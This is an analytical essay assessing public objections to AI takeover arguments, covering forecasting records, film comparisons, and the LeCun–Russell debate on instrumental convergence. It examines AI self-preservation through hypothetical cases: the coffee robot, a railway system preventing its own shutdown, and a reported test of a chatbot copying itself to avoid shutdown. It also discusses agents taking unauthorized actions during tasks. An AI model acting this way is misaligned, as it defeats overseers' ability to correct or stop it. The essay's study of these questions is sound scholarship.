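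Brooks's claim that most predictions had been wrong does not match these numbers. The study counted 15 failed predictions out of 95, and most of the others gave dates that had not yet passed. The method also meant that no prediction could yet count as a success, because until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its arrival has either failed or is still open. This would be true whether human-level AI was ten years away or five hundred. The failures show that those forecasters underestimated the difficulty, but not by how much.

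The study also offers little support for "centuries", since only seven of the 95 predictions gave dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala warned that people can often estimate how long a large amount of routine work will take, but can rarely predict when someone will have a necessary new idea. They observed that mathematicians seldom try to predict when a famous problem will be solved. Brooks believed that AI needed innovations much harder than landing an aircraft on a branch, and if he was right, his forecast was the kind that Armstrong and Sotala trusted least.

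Brooks might reply that he used the record only to dismiss other people's dates, and relied on his technical knowledge for his own. That would be consistent if he could show that his knowledge made him a better forecaster than the people in the study, but the essay doesn't try to show this. It also leaves out the researchers' conclusion that everyone should become much less certain about any date for AI. In a talk on the study, Armstrong told his audience to "spread those error bars", which would make room for early dates as well as late ones.

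Armstrong and Sotala explicitly separated predictions of dates from other claims about AI. They put Omohundro's argument that AI systems will have certain dangerous tendencies in another category, which they left for later work. Failed predictions of dates therefore have no bearing on premise 4 of the takeover argument, which concerns the goals advanced machines would have, not when anyone will build them.

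### The error in the study

In May 2016, Grace reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column recording who was an expert. One of the eight columns recording how forecasters had reached their predictions was headed "expert authority", and it contained 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts.

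The "expert" label seems to have covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts said. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model or an argument was therefore labeled a "non-expert". Five people, including Brooks, appeared under both labels. According to Grace, these duplicates made up only a little over 10% of the data, so they do not explain the whole result.

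Armstrong supplied new figures for each group of forecasters. "AGI researchers" are those who work on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broad human-like abilities.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

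After the correction, the groups no longer look alike, though they are small and Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. Researchers in the wider field named the popular near-term range half as often as AGI researchers did, and twice as often as people in none of the three named groups. The correction also changes what the percentages can show, since a difference between groups may reflect knowledge or merely who chooses to join each group.

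Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, accepted the error but maintained that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. He gave three reasons that the error did not affect: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and forecasting AI lacks the conditions under which people normally become good at a task. The disagreement is the strongest evidence, because forecasters whose dates are fifty years apart cannot all be right. The failures are weaker evidence, for the reason already given. The third reason draws on psychological research, which finds that experts do best on repeated problems with quick feedback. Someone who predicts human-level AI decades ahead must wait decades for feedback and may never get it.

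Brooks could not have known in 2014 about an error that Grace reported in 2016. The correction removes his evidence that experts do no better than anyone else, but he could still argue that nobody has shown any skill at this kind of forecast. It may also restore some weight to the opinions of AI researchers, including his own, although it does not show that they forecast well.

### How general was the optimism?

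The claim that AI researchers have always promised too much is exaggerated. Muehlhauser found that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that people often quote the field's most famous forecasts without their context. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But in the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem-solving. It is therefore unclear whether he was predicting human-level AI in the modern sense.

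Another notorious forecast may never have been made. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying so. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Grace lists Darrach among the people the 2012 study appears to have misclassified, because it labeled his entry "expert authority".

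A 1972 survey, taken a year before Lighthill's report, gives a better idea of what researchers in general believed. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. When Brooks wrote in 2014, only the 27% had been proved wrong. The organisers do not seem to have asked how confident respondents were, so it is unclear whether the rest held their views firmly.

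Some researchers doubted rapid progress even earlier. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference that started the field. In 1963 he considered what to do if machines became smarter than people and started to take over, and said this bridge was "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it". He reasoned that existing machines had little intelligence and were difficult to program for general problems. His reasoning resembles the objections of 2014, and his judgement was sound for the decades that followed.

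Muehlhauser was also impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* criticized the methods of the day. Muehlhauser thought the criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He guessed that forty hours of study in the 1960s would probably have brought him closer to Shannon's view than to Simon's, though he admitted he could not know how the arguments would have looked without hindsight.

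If he is right, some forecasts of that period had value, because people who examined what the programs could and could not do reached better conclusions than people who trusted the founders' enthusiasm. This supports the technical part of Brooks's essay more than his appeal to the record. It is also a reason to examine each 2014 forecaster's argument, optimistic or pessimistic, instead of rejecting them all because Simon was wrong.

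The collection of forecasts itself draws on a narrow set of people. In a version with 65 forecasts, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with different contacts, for example in machine learning, would have found a different set. Sceptics may also have had less reason to publish a date. Patterns in the collection may therefore reflect who was asked and who wrote more than they reflect the field.

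### Between five and five hundred years

McCarthy declined to name a date for AI, saying it could take five to five hundred years, a remark Slate Star Codex quotes from McAllester. Muehlhauser traced it back to 1977, when McCarthy said that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs and called for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. The midpoint rule in Armstrong and Sotala's study would have turned his range into a forecast of AI in 252 years.

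If every year in the range is equally likely, the chance of arrival within *T* years is (*T* − 5)/495. If every doubling of the wait is equally likely, which is an even spread on a logarithmic scale, the chance is ln(*T*/5)/ln(500/5). The two probabilities remain far apart well beyond the next few decades.

| Arrival within | Even over the years | Even on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 5% | 39% |
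| 100 years | 19% | 65% |
| 300 years | 60% | 89% |

The logarithmic version suits someone unsure whether the wait is closer to ten years or several hundred, while the even version suits someone with no reason to think one calendar year likelier than another. The middle estimate is about 252 years under the even version and 50 under the logarithmic one. Neither version supports Brooks's advice not to worry for a few hundred years, since both make arrival within 300 years more likely than not. That advice requires strong evidence that AI will come late, and there is no such evidence if the timing is a "completely open question."

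A sceptic could object that the calculation assumes human-level AI will arrive within 500 years. If there is a one-half chance that it won't, every figure in the table halves, and the 30-year chance falls to between about 2.5% and 19%, depending on the scale.

The same range can be used to estimate how much the years of failure should count. If the five hundred years began in 1977, 37 of them had passed without human-level AI by 2014. On the logarithmic scale, the chance of arrival in the next 30 years was then ln(67/37)/ln(500/37), or about 23%, down from 39% at the start. On the even scale it was 30/463, or about 6%, slightly higher than at the start. Decades of failure can therefore be a good reason to lower a high estimate, but they don't bring the chance close to zero on either scale.

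Someone could accept any of these figures and still object to making takeover risk a priority, because that objection depends on what researchers could usefully do in 2015, not on how earlier forecasts turned out. The uncertainty in the record also gave a careful reader in 2014 grounds to distrust confident early dates, such as Legg's mid-2020s, as well as Brooks's estimate of centuries.

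## Public statements about film robots and machines with human motives

Many of the researchers who thought human-level AI was distant also had a view on the separate question of what it would do. They said that people feared AI because of films, or because they imagined machines with human motives. Both replies bear on premise 4 of the takeover argument, which holds that the goals of advanced machines may differ from ours by default and that most goals would give a machine reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.

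### Films and the press

In a November 2014 essay on Robohub, Rodney Brooks wrote that the fear of machine takeover was nothing new, and named *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) and *I, Robot* (2004). He wrote that in all of them a computer decides humans can't be trusted to run things and starts murdering them.

The list shows that the fear is old and popular, which has no bearing on whether it is justified. Studios have also made films about real dangers, such as epidemics and asteroid impacts. Naming a film answers an argument only if the argument depends on something the film-makers invented. It would answer someone who expects robots to revolt only because he saw it happen in *I, Robot*. Omohundro's argument rested on a calculation of how many games a chess robot could expect to win if its owners left it on, which does not depend on any film.

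*2001* is also an awkward example for Brooks. Its computer, HAL, tells an astronaut that the mission is too important to let him jeopardize it. HAL protects itself to finish a task, which is close to Omohundro's reasoning. Dismissing the film does not show a mistake in that reasoning.

In August 2014 the *Guardian* published *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (2014) by the British roboticist Alan Winfield. The two-sentence summary on Robohub describes "doomsayers" who believe that machines like Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films, will grow ever cleverer until they overwhelm humanity. The second sentence is "They're wrong." A summary this short can't be expected to include an argument, and an editor may well have written it, so it is weak evidence about Winfield's own reasons. But many people read only headlines and teasers, and these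 readers would have got the impression that people worried about AI believed in Skynet.

In the longer March 2015 article in Popular Science, the writer defined superintelligence as the point "when AI outsmarts people (and then enslaves and slaughters them)". This definition assumes the outcome shown in films, but the dispute was over whether a machine that outsmarted people would go on to harm them. The writer also accused Musk and Hawking of "specious assumptions" that came more from science fiction than from the real world, but did not identify any. The only reasons in the article that bear on the takeover argument are about how far off advanced AI is and how hard it is to build.

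Dileep George, the Vicarious co-founder who had defended his company's CAPTCHA claims against LeCun, said in the March article that researchers had an obligation to educate the public about "the difference between Hollywood and reality". Bengio complained of "fear-mongering", which he thought might confuse the public and put off investors and students. He also worried that "crazy people" who believed in an extreme danger to humanity might target researchers. That is a serious concern about the effects of believing the argument, but it gives no reason to think the argument false. Bengio had offered such a reason, against premise 2, in the magazine's January article, but the March article did not include it.

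The researchers also had good reason to complain about the press. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, called much popular coverage of AI "sensationalist and potentially misleading", though he thought the public needs evocative stories to approach such a technical subject. People who took the risk seriously disliked the coverage too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published many of the arguments for concern, regretted in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that most readers would remember only that Stephen Hawking found AI scary, and not the reasoning behind his view. When Grace (2017) read machine-learning researchers' complaints about what outsiders got wrong, she wondered which were meant for people like her and which for those who "put pictures of Terminator on everything".

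A scientist is right to object when a newspaper prints a picture of the Terminator next to an article on speech recognition, but that objection applies to Bostrom's argument only if the argument depends on the picture. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, blurred the difference between objecting to the press coverage and objecting to the argument when he defended researchers' forecasts in 2016. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he asked whom people were going to trust, "the people with their hands on the pulse or Hollywood?" Russell and Legg also knew the field closely, and they thought the risk deserved work.

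Asked about Hawking, Musk and Gates in the same interview, Etzioni granted that over a thousand years or the indefinite future it was "absolutely" possible that AI could spell doom for the human race. He complained that the word "eventually" got lost before the message reached the public. So he did not think the danger was merely a film plot, and he disagreed with Bostrom largely about timing and priorities.

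### What the Roomba lacked

Brooks's second reply was that machines have no intentions. He wrote that deep learning does not give a machine "intent", overarching goals or "wants", and that a machine would need both an intent and an understanding of human motives to be evil. He thought the Roomba perhaps had more volition than any other robot. It comes out on schedule and finds its way around rearranged furniture. When its sensors pick up the sound of dirt in the airflow, it circles the spot until the noise drops below a set level. But it does not know that people have anything to do with the dirt, or that houses exist. Brooks wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years.

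Brooks's argument is convincing as a description of the robots of 2014, and it counts against dangerous machines arriving soon. He said that to succeed, a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could outmanoeuvre people, and enough insight into humans to outwit them. The takeover argument also requires a very capable machine, though not necessarily one with hands of its own. Most of what Brooks wrote about intent concerns malevolence, which the takeover argument does not require.

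His own robot, the Roomba, has no wish to live, but it has three separate ways of detecting a drop in the floor so that it does not fall down the stairs. Its engineers presumably added the sensors because a robot that has fallen cannot finish cleaning the floor above. Omohundro claimed that a machine able to plan would work out for itself that its goal required self-protection, including in situations its engineers had not thought of.

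A few months later, Brooks made a related point about chess programs in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). He observed that programs on ordinary laptops outranked every human player in history, yet a program "doesn't know that it is outsmarting the person" or even that it is playing a game. People who see such a performance assume the general competence a human player would have. He compared them to someone who sees a more efficient car engine and expects warp drives soon. His warning against overestimating narrow programs is fair, but a chess program wins without knowing that it is playing. Its opponent is safe outside the game only because the program can do nothing except choose chess moves.

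The philosopher John Searle took the point about intentions further in his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a passage MIRI quotes, he argued that a maliciously motivated machine is dangerous only if its malice is real, that real malice requires consciousness, and that computers are not conscious but only behave as if they had a psychology. Bostrom had said that his definition of superintelligence took no position on consciousness, and his argument depends only on behaviour, because a machine that acts as if it had a goal is equally dangerous whether or not it experiences anything.

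Russell replied to Brooks and others that the concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He defined a decision's quality as how well its expected results score on an objective that people have specified. He also warned that if the objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values.

Suppose a system divides ten units of water between a factory and a town, with *x* units for the factory and *y* for the town, so that *x* + *y* = 10. If its objective is to maximize *x*, the best choice is *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, and the town gets nothing even though nobody gave the system a motive to hurt it. If the objective were *x* + 4√*y*, the best choice would be *x* = 6 and *y* = 4. The numbers are invented, but they show that the designers must remember the town and decide how much its water matters. The example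 also shows the limits of Russell's point, because if the factory and the town drew on separate rivers, the system would gain nothing by emptying the town's.

### Etzioni's calculator

Etzioni, who had co-written a paper on long-term AI safety in 1994, made the best-known version of this charge in December 2014, in an essay for the online magazine Backchannel. UW CSE, his university department, reprinted extracts as *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the popular dystopian vision of AI fails because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". The vision assumes that a smart computer "will create its own goals, and have its own will", in a sentence that SeekingEternity (2014), in *Etzioni*, brought to the forum LessWrong for discussion. Etzioni compared the idea that an AI would act for its own purposes to the idea that a calculator would start doing sums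 unprompted.

The remaining extracts give other kinds of reasons. Etzioni wrote that current programs could not pass fourth-grade science tests, which is a point about timing. He thought the confusion came from our fear of becoming irrelevant, which is a guess about the psychology of worried people. He also warned that if fear led us to constrain AI, we could lose advances that would save lives. This is a real drawback of restrictions, and anyone who proposes them has to weigh it.

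Etzioni's central claim depends on what "autonomy" means. A system could be autonomous because it chooses its own ultimate goals, or because it pursues an assigned goal without asking for approval at each step. He was right that intelligence does not bring the first kind of autonomy, but the takeover argument requires only the second.

Suppose a railway gives a system the job of keeping its trains on time. To be useful, the system must work out intermediate steps, such as ordering spare parts before the old ones fail. These steps are goals of a sort, but the system has derived them from its task. Suppose it can also predict the effect of its own shutdown. More trains will run late if the managers switch it off and put nothing as good in its place, so it has the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to prefer a plan that keeps it running. If the system can prevent the shutdown, and nothing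 in its objective counts against doing so, it will prevent it. It can do all this without inventing a new ultimate goal, resenting its managers or feeling anything.

The example works only if the system can predict its own shutdown, has some way to affect it, and scores its plans by what happens afterwards. A calculator meets none of these conditions, and neither did the translation programs and image classifiers of 2014. Etzioni's comparison was accurate for the AI of his day, but proponents of takeover scenarios were talking about systems that would meet all three conditions.

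Others made the same charge in November 2014 on the website Edge, in the discussion that followed Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), MIRI welcomed the second remark as a statement of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker had accepted half of premise 4, apparently while thinking he was refuting it. He did not mention the other half in the passage, that most goals favour self-preservation and acquiring resources.

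MIRI overstated its case by claiming that world takeover would serve nearly every goal a superhuman AI might have. Bostrom had allowed for exceptions, such as an agent with strong rivals. Critics who encountered MIRI's version of the argument had some reason to think it exaggerated.

### Tools without lasting goals

Etzioni's comparison supports a better objection if we read it as advice to designers. A calculator does one sum and stops. It has no aim that lasts from one sum to the next, so switching it off in between defeats no goal. A far more capable system could work the same way. Asked how to treat a disease, it would list options and then do nothing until the next question. Such a system has no lasting goal that would give it a reason to preserve itself. If people can get most of what they want from AI by building tools of this kind, they can avoid building the agents that premise 4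 describes, and nobody has to write down human values in a formula. This objection does address the argument, because it is a reason to doubt that dangerous goals arise by default.

In the week after Etzioni's essay appeared, readers on LessWrong argued about whether intelligence could be separated from autonomy. A commenter called Kawoomba wrote that a tool is only one loop away from being an agent. The loop is a short program that queries the tool for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and repeats. Once a tool is good at planning, almost anyone with access can add the loop. Kawoomba could not believe that a smart person would miss this without some motive. Another commenter, chaosmage, agreed about the loop but thought the insult was a mistake. In chaosmage's view, people who worried about AI had not shown rigorously that general intelligence and autonomy always come together,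 so Etzioni was entitled to keep them apart, and calling him biased would not persuade him.

Chaosmage had the stronger argument. The loop shows that tools are easy to convert into agents, but a converted tool need not be dangerous. An agent with an hour to finish its task, a small budget and no access to its own controls has little scope to protect itself or gather resources. But companies have reasons to allow more scope. MIRI pointed to the economic incentives to make planning systems more powerful and more general, and a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and costs more to run. The advice to build only tools keeps people safe as long as nearly everyone follows it, so a critic who relies on it should explain why they would.

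In 2016 Etzioni called on researchers to build "AI guardians", programs that would monitor other AI programs, for instance by checking that loan software obeyed the law. He wanted the idea to counter the *Terminator* image of AI as a single evil force. His reasoning was sound to the extent that many separate systems can check one another. He admitted that guardians were "very much a vision at this point".

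### Fetching the coffee

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the fullest version of the charge in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They began with HAL and Skynet and then gave a biological argument. They argued that natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, and that our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain social dominance, so we have come to associate intelligence with dominance. AI never went through natural selection, and intelligence by itself doesn't produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They cited orangutans, which are highly intelligent and mostly solitary, and Asian elephants, whose females live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies while the males fight over mates. They concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

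This is a good argument against the view that intelligence brings ambition, an idea Yudkowsky had rejected in 2006. When LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, a reader named Elliot Olds objected that people worried about AI expected it to seek power as a means to other goals, and said he had never seen LeCun address this directly. Russell, Bengio and others joined the discussion, which a LessWrong post preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

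Russell gave the example of a robot in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses a sequence of actions to maximize its expected reward. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. With the coffee worth 1 and a 1% chance of shutdown, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is the best plan whenever the chance of shutdown is above zero, even though Russell gave the robot no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

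Zador answered that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate. If pressing the button carries a 5% chance that other people stop the robot, the expected value of pressing falls to 0.95 and the robot does better to leave the person alone. Russell rightly complained that this changed the example, and Zador had found no error in the mathematics. But his change makes the model more realistic, and it shows that the robot's best plan depends on how easily people can stop it. This gives much more reason to expect good behaviour from weak machines than from very powerful ones.

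LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He added that cars without brakes would also kill people, which is why manufacturers fit brakes.

To add a safeguard to the coffee robot, its designers could subtract 1 from the reward whenever it harms someone. Pressing the button is then worth 0, and the robot leaves the person alone. But if it can put its off-switch where nobody can reach it, it harms no one and can again expect a reward of 1. Zador had suggested a forcefield around the switch as an alternative to killing people, and Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. The designers can add a penalty for that too, and then for the next workaround they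 think of. Richard Mallah argued in the same thread that there are too many such caveats to add one by one, and that commercial pressure would push companies to sell systems before they were safe enough.

LeCun also argued that a robot that has delivered the coffee has no further reason to protect itself, which is a fair point about tasks with a definite end. He said designers could include a way to add new terms to the objective when something goes wrong. He noted that machines are physically vulnerable, and that even a virus can kill a far more intelligent organism. He also claimed that a second machine built only to stop the first would win "every time" if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones. He gave no evidence for "every time", and the second machine would need a correct objective of its own.

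LeCun and Russell also disagreed about a case at Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that Facebook's staff were not stupid, yet they had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought this unremarkable because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them. Each was partly right, since capable people do choose bad objectives and can often repair them afterwards. But Facebook's software could not resist the repair, so the case cannot show what would happen with a system that could.

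By the end, LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a set of incentives, so objectives must be open to correction. He still thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective nobody could change. Bengio, who later changed his own view of the risk, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell was not. Bengio added that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

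LeCun also objected that AI systems were tools, and he argued this with more authority than Etzioni had with his calculator comparison. He wrote that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. Engineers trained a system to optimize an objective, but it then carried out its task without regard to that objective, so it could not spontaneously depart from what it had learned. He added that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world. Russell replied that one need not know how future systems will work to ask what happens if engineers keep giving them fixed objectives and make the systems better at achieving those objectives.

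The *Scientific American* essay only rebuts a claim that the main proponents rejected. In the Facebook thread, nearly five years after the first round of public statements, LeCun argued against premise 4 as the proponents had stated it. His case now depended on the people and companies designing the machines being competent and able to correct their mistakes in time, instead of on machines lacking human motives. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* sided more often with Russell and Bengio but credited LeCun and Zador with some good points, and warned that the thread might confuse a newcomer.

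### Agents in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 companies were building AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task assigned by a person without approval for each one. Reports from 2025 and 2026 include cases in which agents, in trying to complete their tasks, took actions nobody had authorized. Both sides of the old dispute could find some support in these cases.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examined a test that had helped spread the idea of a machine survival instinct. Researchers instructed a chatbot to advance the worldwide adoption of renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email explaining that the company no longer wanted this and was shutting the chatbot down. The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, concluded, "They want to survive like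 we do."

That sentence can fairly be called anthropomorphic. When the magazine asked Hinton whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has a survival instinct, he answered with the argument about subgoals, which applies to any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create them. This is Omohundro's position, and it is not anthropomorphic. A listener who had heard only the first version could reasonably have thought that the worry came from confusing machines with people.

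The test is modest evidence that a system with a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. The researchers had supplied the unlimited goal, the threat and the means of escape, so the result reveals little about how often agents behave this way without such a setup. A chatbot that has learned from human writing may also be continuing a familiar story about a computer that resists being shut down. If so, the film objection becomes a hypothesis about what causes the behaviour, which researchers can test by varying the scenario. Even if a program had learned the behaviour from *2001*, its intrusion into a real server could still harm the owner.

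Cases in which an agent takes unsanctioned action on an ordinary task bear more directly on what Brooks and Etzioni wrote. A person has chosen the goal, and the agent has found a forbidden way to reach it. The agent did something its operators had not allowed, whether or not it has intentions in Brooks's sense or a will in Etzioni's. The calculator is no longer a good comparison for such systems. These cases also weaken the hope that designers would keep to tools, since companies chose to build agents. They count against LeCun's assumption that competent engineers would routinely fit adequate brakes.

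Cases of agents breaking rules to complete tasks are much weaker evidence about takeover, which requires lasting control. Such an agent may have no aim beyond the task and may stop when it has finished. Reports also single out failures, so readers cannot tell from them how common such behaviour is or whether it grows with capability. LeCun claimed that people can correct a bad objective once they notice it, and that claim remains unresolved. To refute it, an agent would have to keep control after its operators had found out and tried to stop it.

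## The AAAI expert panel of 2008 and 2009

Nearly all the statements so far came from individuals talking to reporters or writing opinion pieces. Several years before most of them spoke, the field's professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had asked 25 people to consider the same worries together. The panel had months to read and argue, and its chairs wrote the summary themselves, so no journalist cut reasons from it.

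### The panel and its task

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and AAAI's president at the time, commissioned the study in 2008 and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both dismissed takeover fears in the press about six years later, as well as the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. It did not include Yudkowsky, Omohundro or Bostrom, although Omohundro had been a professor of computer science and published his paper on AI drives in 2008.

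AAAI asked the panel to review and respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Its instructions cited I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who thought a "singularity" inevitable. They also mentioned films and the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Members were asked to consider when and in what ways AI might succeed, and whether guidelines or policies should limit the behaviour of autonomous systems. AAAI had therefore pointed the panel to the classic source for premise 2 (the step to superintelligence) and invited it to assess premise 5 (that people can do useful work in advance).

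The members divided into three subgroups. David McAllester, the Chicago researcher who thought nobody could rule out an early arrival of human-level AI, chaired the subgroup on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe chaired one on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz chaired one on ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the 25 members met at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. Ng attended, but Etzioni is not on AAAI's list of attendees.

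Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, explained that they chose to meet at Asilomar mainly because it was "a fabulous place", but also because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. They hoped to write something as crisp and digestible as the biologists' report, but they thought the two situations were different. The biologists had just learned to modify genes and met during a moratorium on some of their own research, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

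### What the chairs reported

The panel presented its highlights in public on 15 July 2009, in a one-hour session at a large AI conference in Pasadena. The programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists eight speakers, including Horvitz, Selman, Tambe and Waltz. McAllester is not listed, possibly because he was not free. Ten days later the *New York Times* ran an article headed "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", one of two press reports listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*.

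The chairs' interim report in August gave nearly the opposite impression. Horvitz and Selman wrote that there was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They attributed such ideas to the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists. The first subgroup thought these people dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary opportunities and difficulties of putting AI to use. The only futurist Horvitz and Selman named was Ray Kurzweil, as a spokesman for the utopian version. They cited novels and films about out-of-control robots for the catastrophic version.

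The panel had also reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so its members were not relying only on films. But the report doesn't identify those writings or any mistake in them. It also doesn't mention machines preserving themselves or acquiring resources, tendencies that Omohundro had described in print the year before. The report therefore doesn't show whether the panel rejected premise 4 or never discussed it.

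McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people and organisations outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely, educating them about the good AI could do, and turning their attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The panel saw value in bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars for its ethical and legal questions. On intelligence explosions, the report suggested only that AI researchers inform others, and did not suggest that the panel consult the people who had written on the subject.

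Two of the panel's other recommendations are hard to reconcile with a simple dismissal. The members agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to minimize unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system means establishing, ideally by proof, that it stays within set limits in every situation it could meet. Testing covers only the situations somebody tries. A system with 60 yes-or-no inputs has 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, and at a million tests a second it would take more than 36,000 years to try them all. Methods that avoid this problem would be useful for aircraft software and for a machine that might resist correction. By recommending this work, the panel accepted a mild form of premise 5, though it did not present the work as a precaution against takeover.

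Some panelists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds of it, which they expected would improve understanding of how likely such events were and what risks they carried. The same report thus proposed both telling the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely and studying how likely it was. The two proposals are consistent if every version looks improbable but some look less improbable than others. Different members may also have made them. The chairs put no number on "low likelihood". One chance in a hundred and one in a million are both low, but for an event that could harm everyone, the first would justify a good deal of work.

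The report also gives no estimate of when human-level AI might arrive, so readers of the summary could not tell whether the panel was thinking of decades or centuries. In the July conference programme, the second subgroup was still studying the nature and timing of disruptive advances, but in August its work appeared under the heading "Shorter-Term Challenges".

The second subgroup made practical recommendations for research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and goals, and on smooth transitions between automated reasoning and human control. It also considered misuse by criminals and hostile governments. The chairs knew of no malicious software that used advanced AI, but they found it easy to imagine programs that would study a person or organisation for a long time and then act against them in secret. They called for work on defences "in advance of evidence of such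 criminal efforts".

Here the panel was willing to prepare for a danger that nobody had yet observed, which is what proponents of the takeover argument asked for in their own case. But computer viruses and people who wrote them already existed, so the panel only had to imagine such people with a better tool. An intelligence explosion would be a new kind of event, which might justify giving it less attention, but the chairs did not draw the comparison.

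### The missing rationale

The proposal to reassure the public included "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", but the report doesn't state that rationale. It comes closest in the passage about Asilomar, where the chairs mention that AI scientists openly call the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, given past hopes. This helps to explain why the panel felt less urgency than the biologists of 1975, but it concerns only timing. The same passage also mentions faster deployment of AI in the real world and the spread of sophisticated methods to developers outside the research community, neither of which is particularly reassuring.

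An interim report may fairly leave its reasons for later, but there seems to have been no later report. Horvitz and Selman wrote in August 2009 that the final version had not yet been issued. The abstract still contained that sentence when they reprinted the text in the book *Singularity Hypotheses* as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. In 2026 AAAI's page on the study still had only the chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and a link to the *New York Times* article. According to AI100, Horvitz explained that the panel's questions proved too large to settle in a single study. This is believable, since they ranged from medical liability to the future of human intelligence. But if the possibility of an intelligence explosion was one of those questions, the plan to reassure the public was premature.

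The 2012 book included two replies. The computer scientist Itamar Arel thought the report reflected the field's "disappointment and frustration" at the lack of a breakthrough. He argued that one might still come fairly soon, perhaps through ideas from neuroscience, and cited "deep machine learning" as one promising method. He added that human-level intelligence need not be human-like, and that researchers should start by assuming such machines were possible and ask how long people would be able to control them. He wrote that simply dismissing these scenarios might prove a historic mistake. Arel's guess about the panel's mood is not evidence that its members were wrong, but the possibility of a breakthrough is a reason not to be reassured by slow progress.

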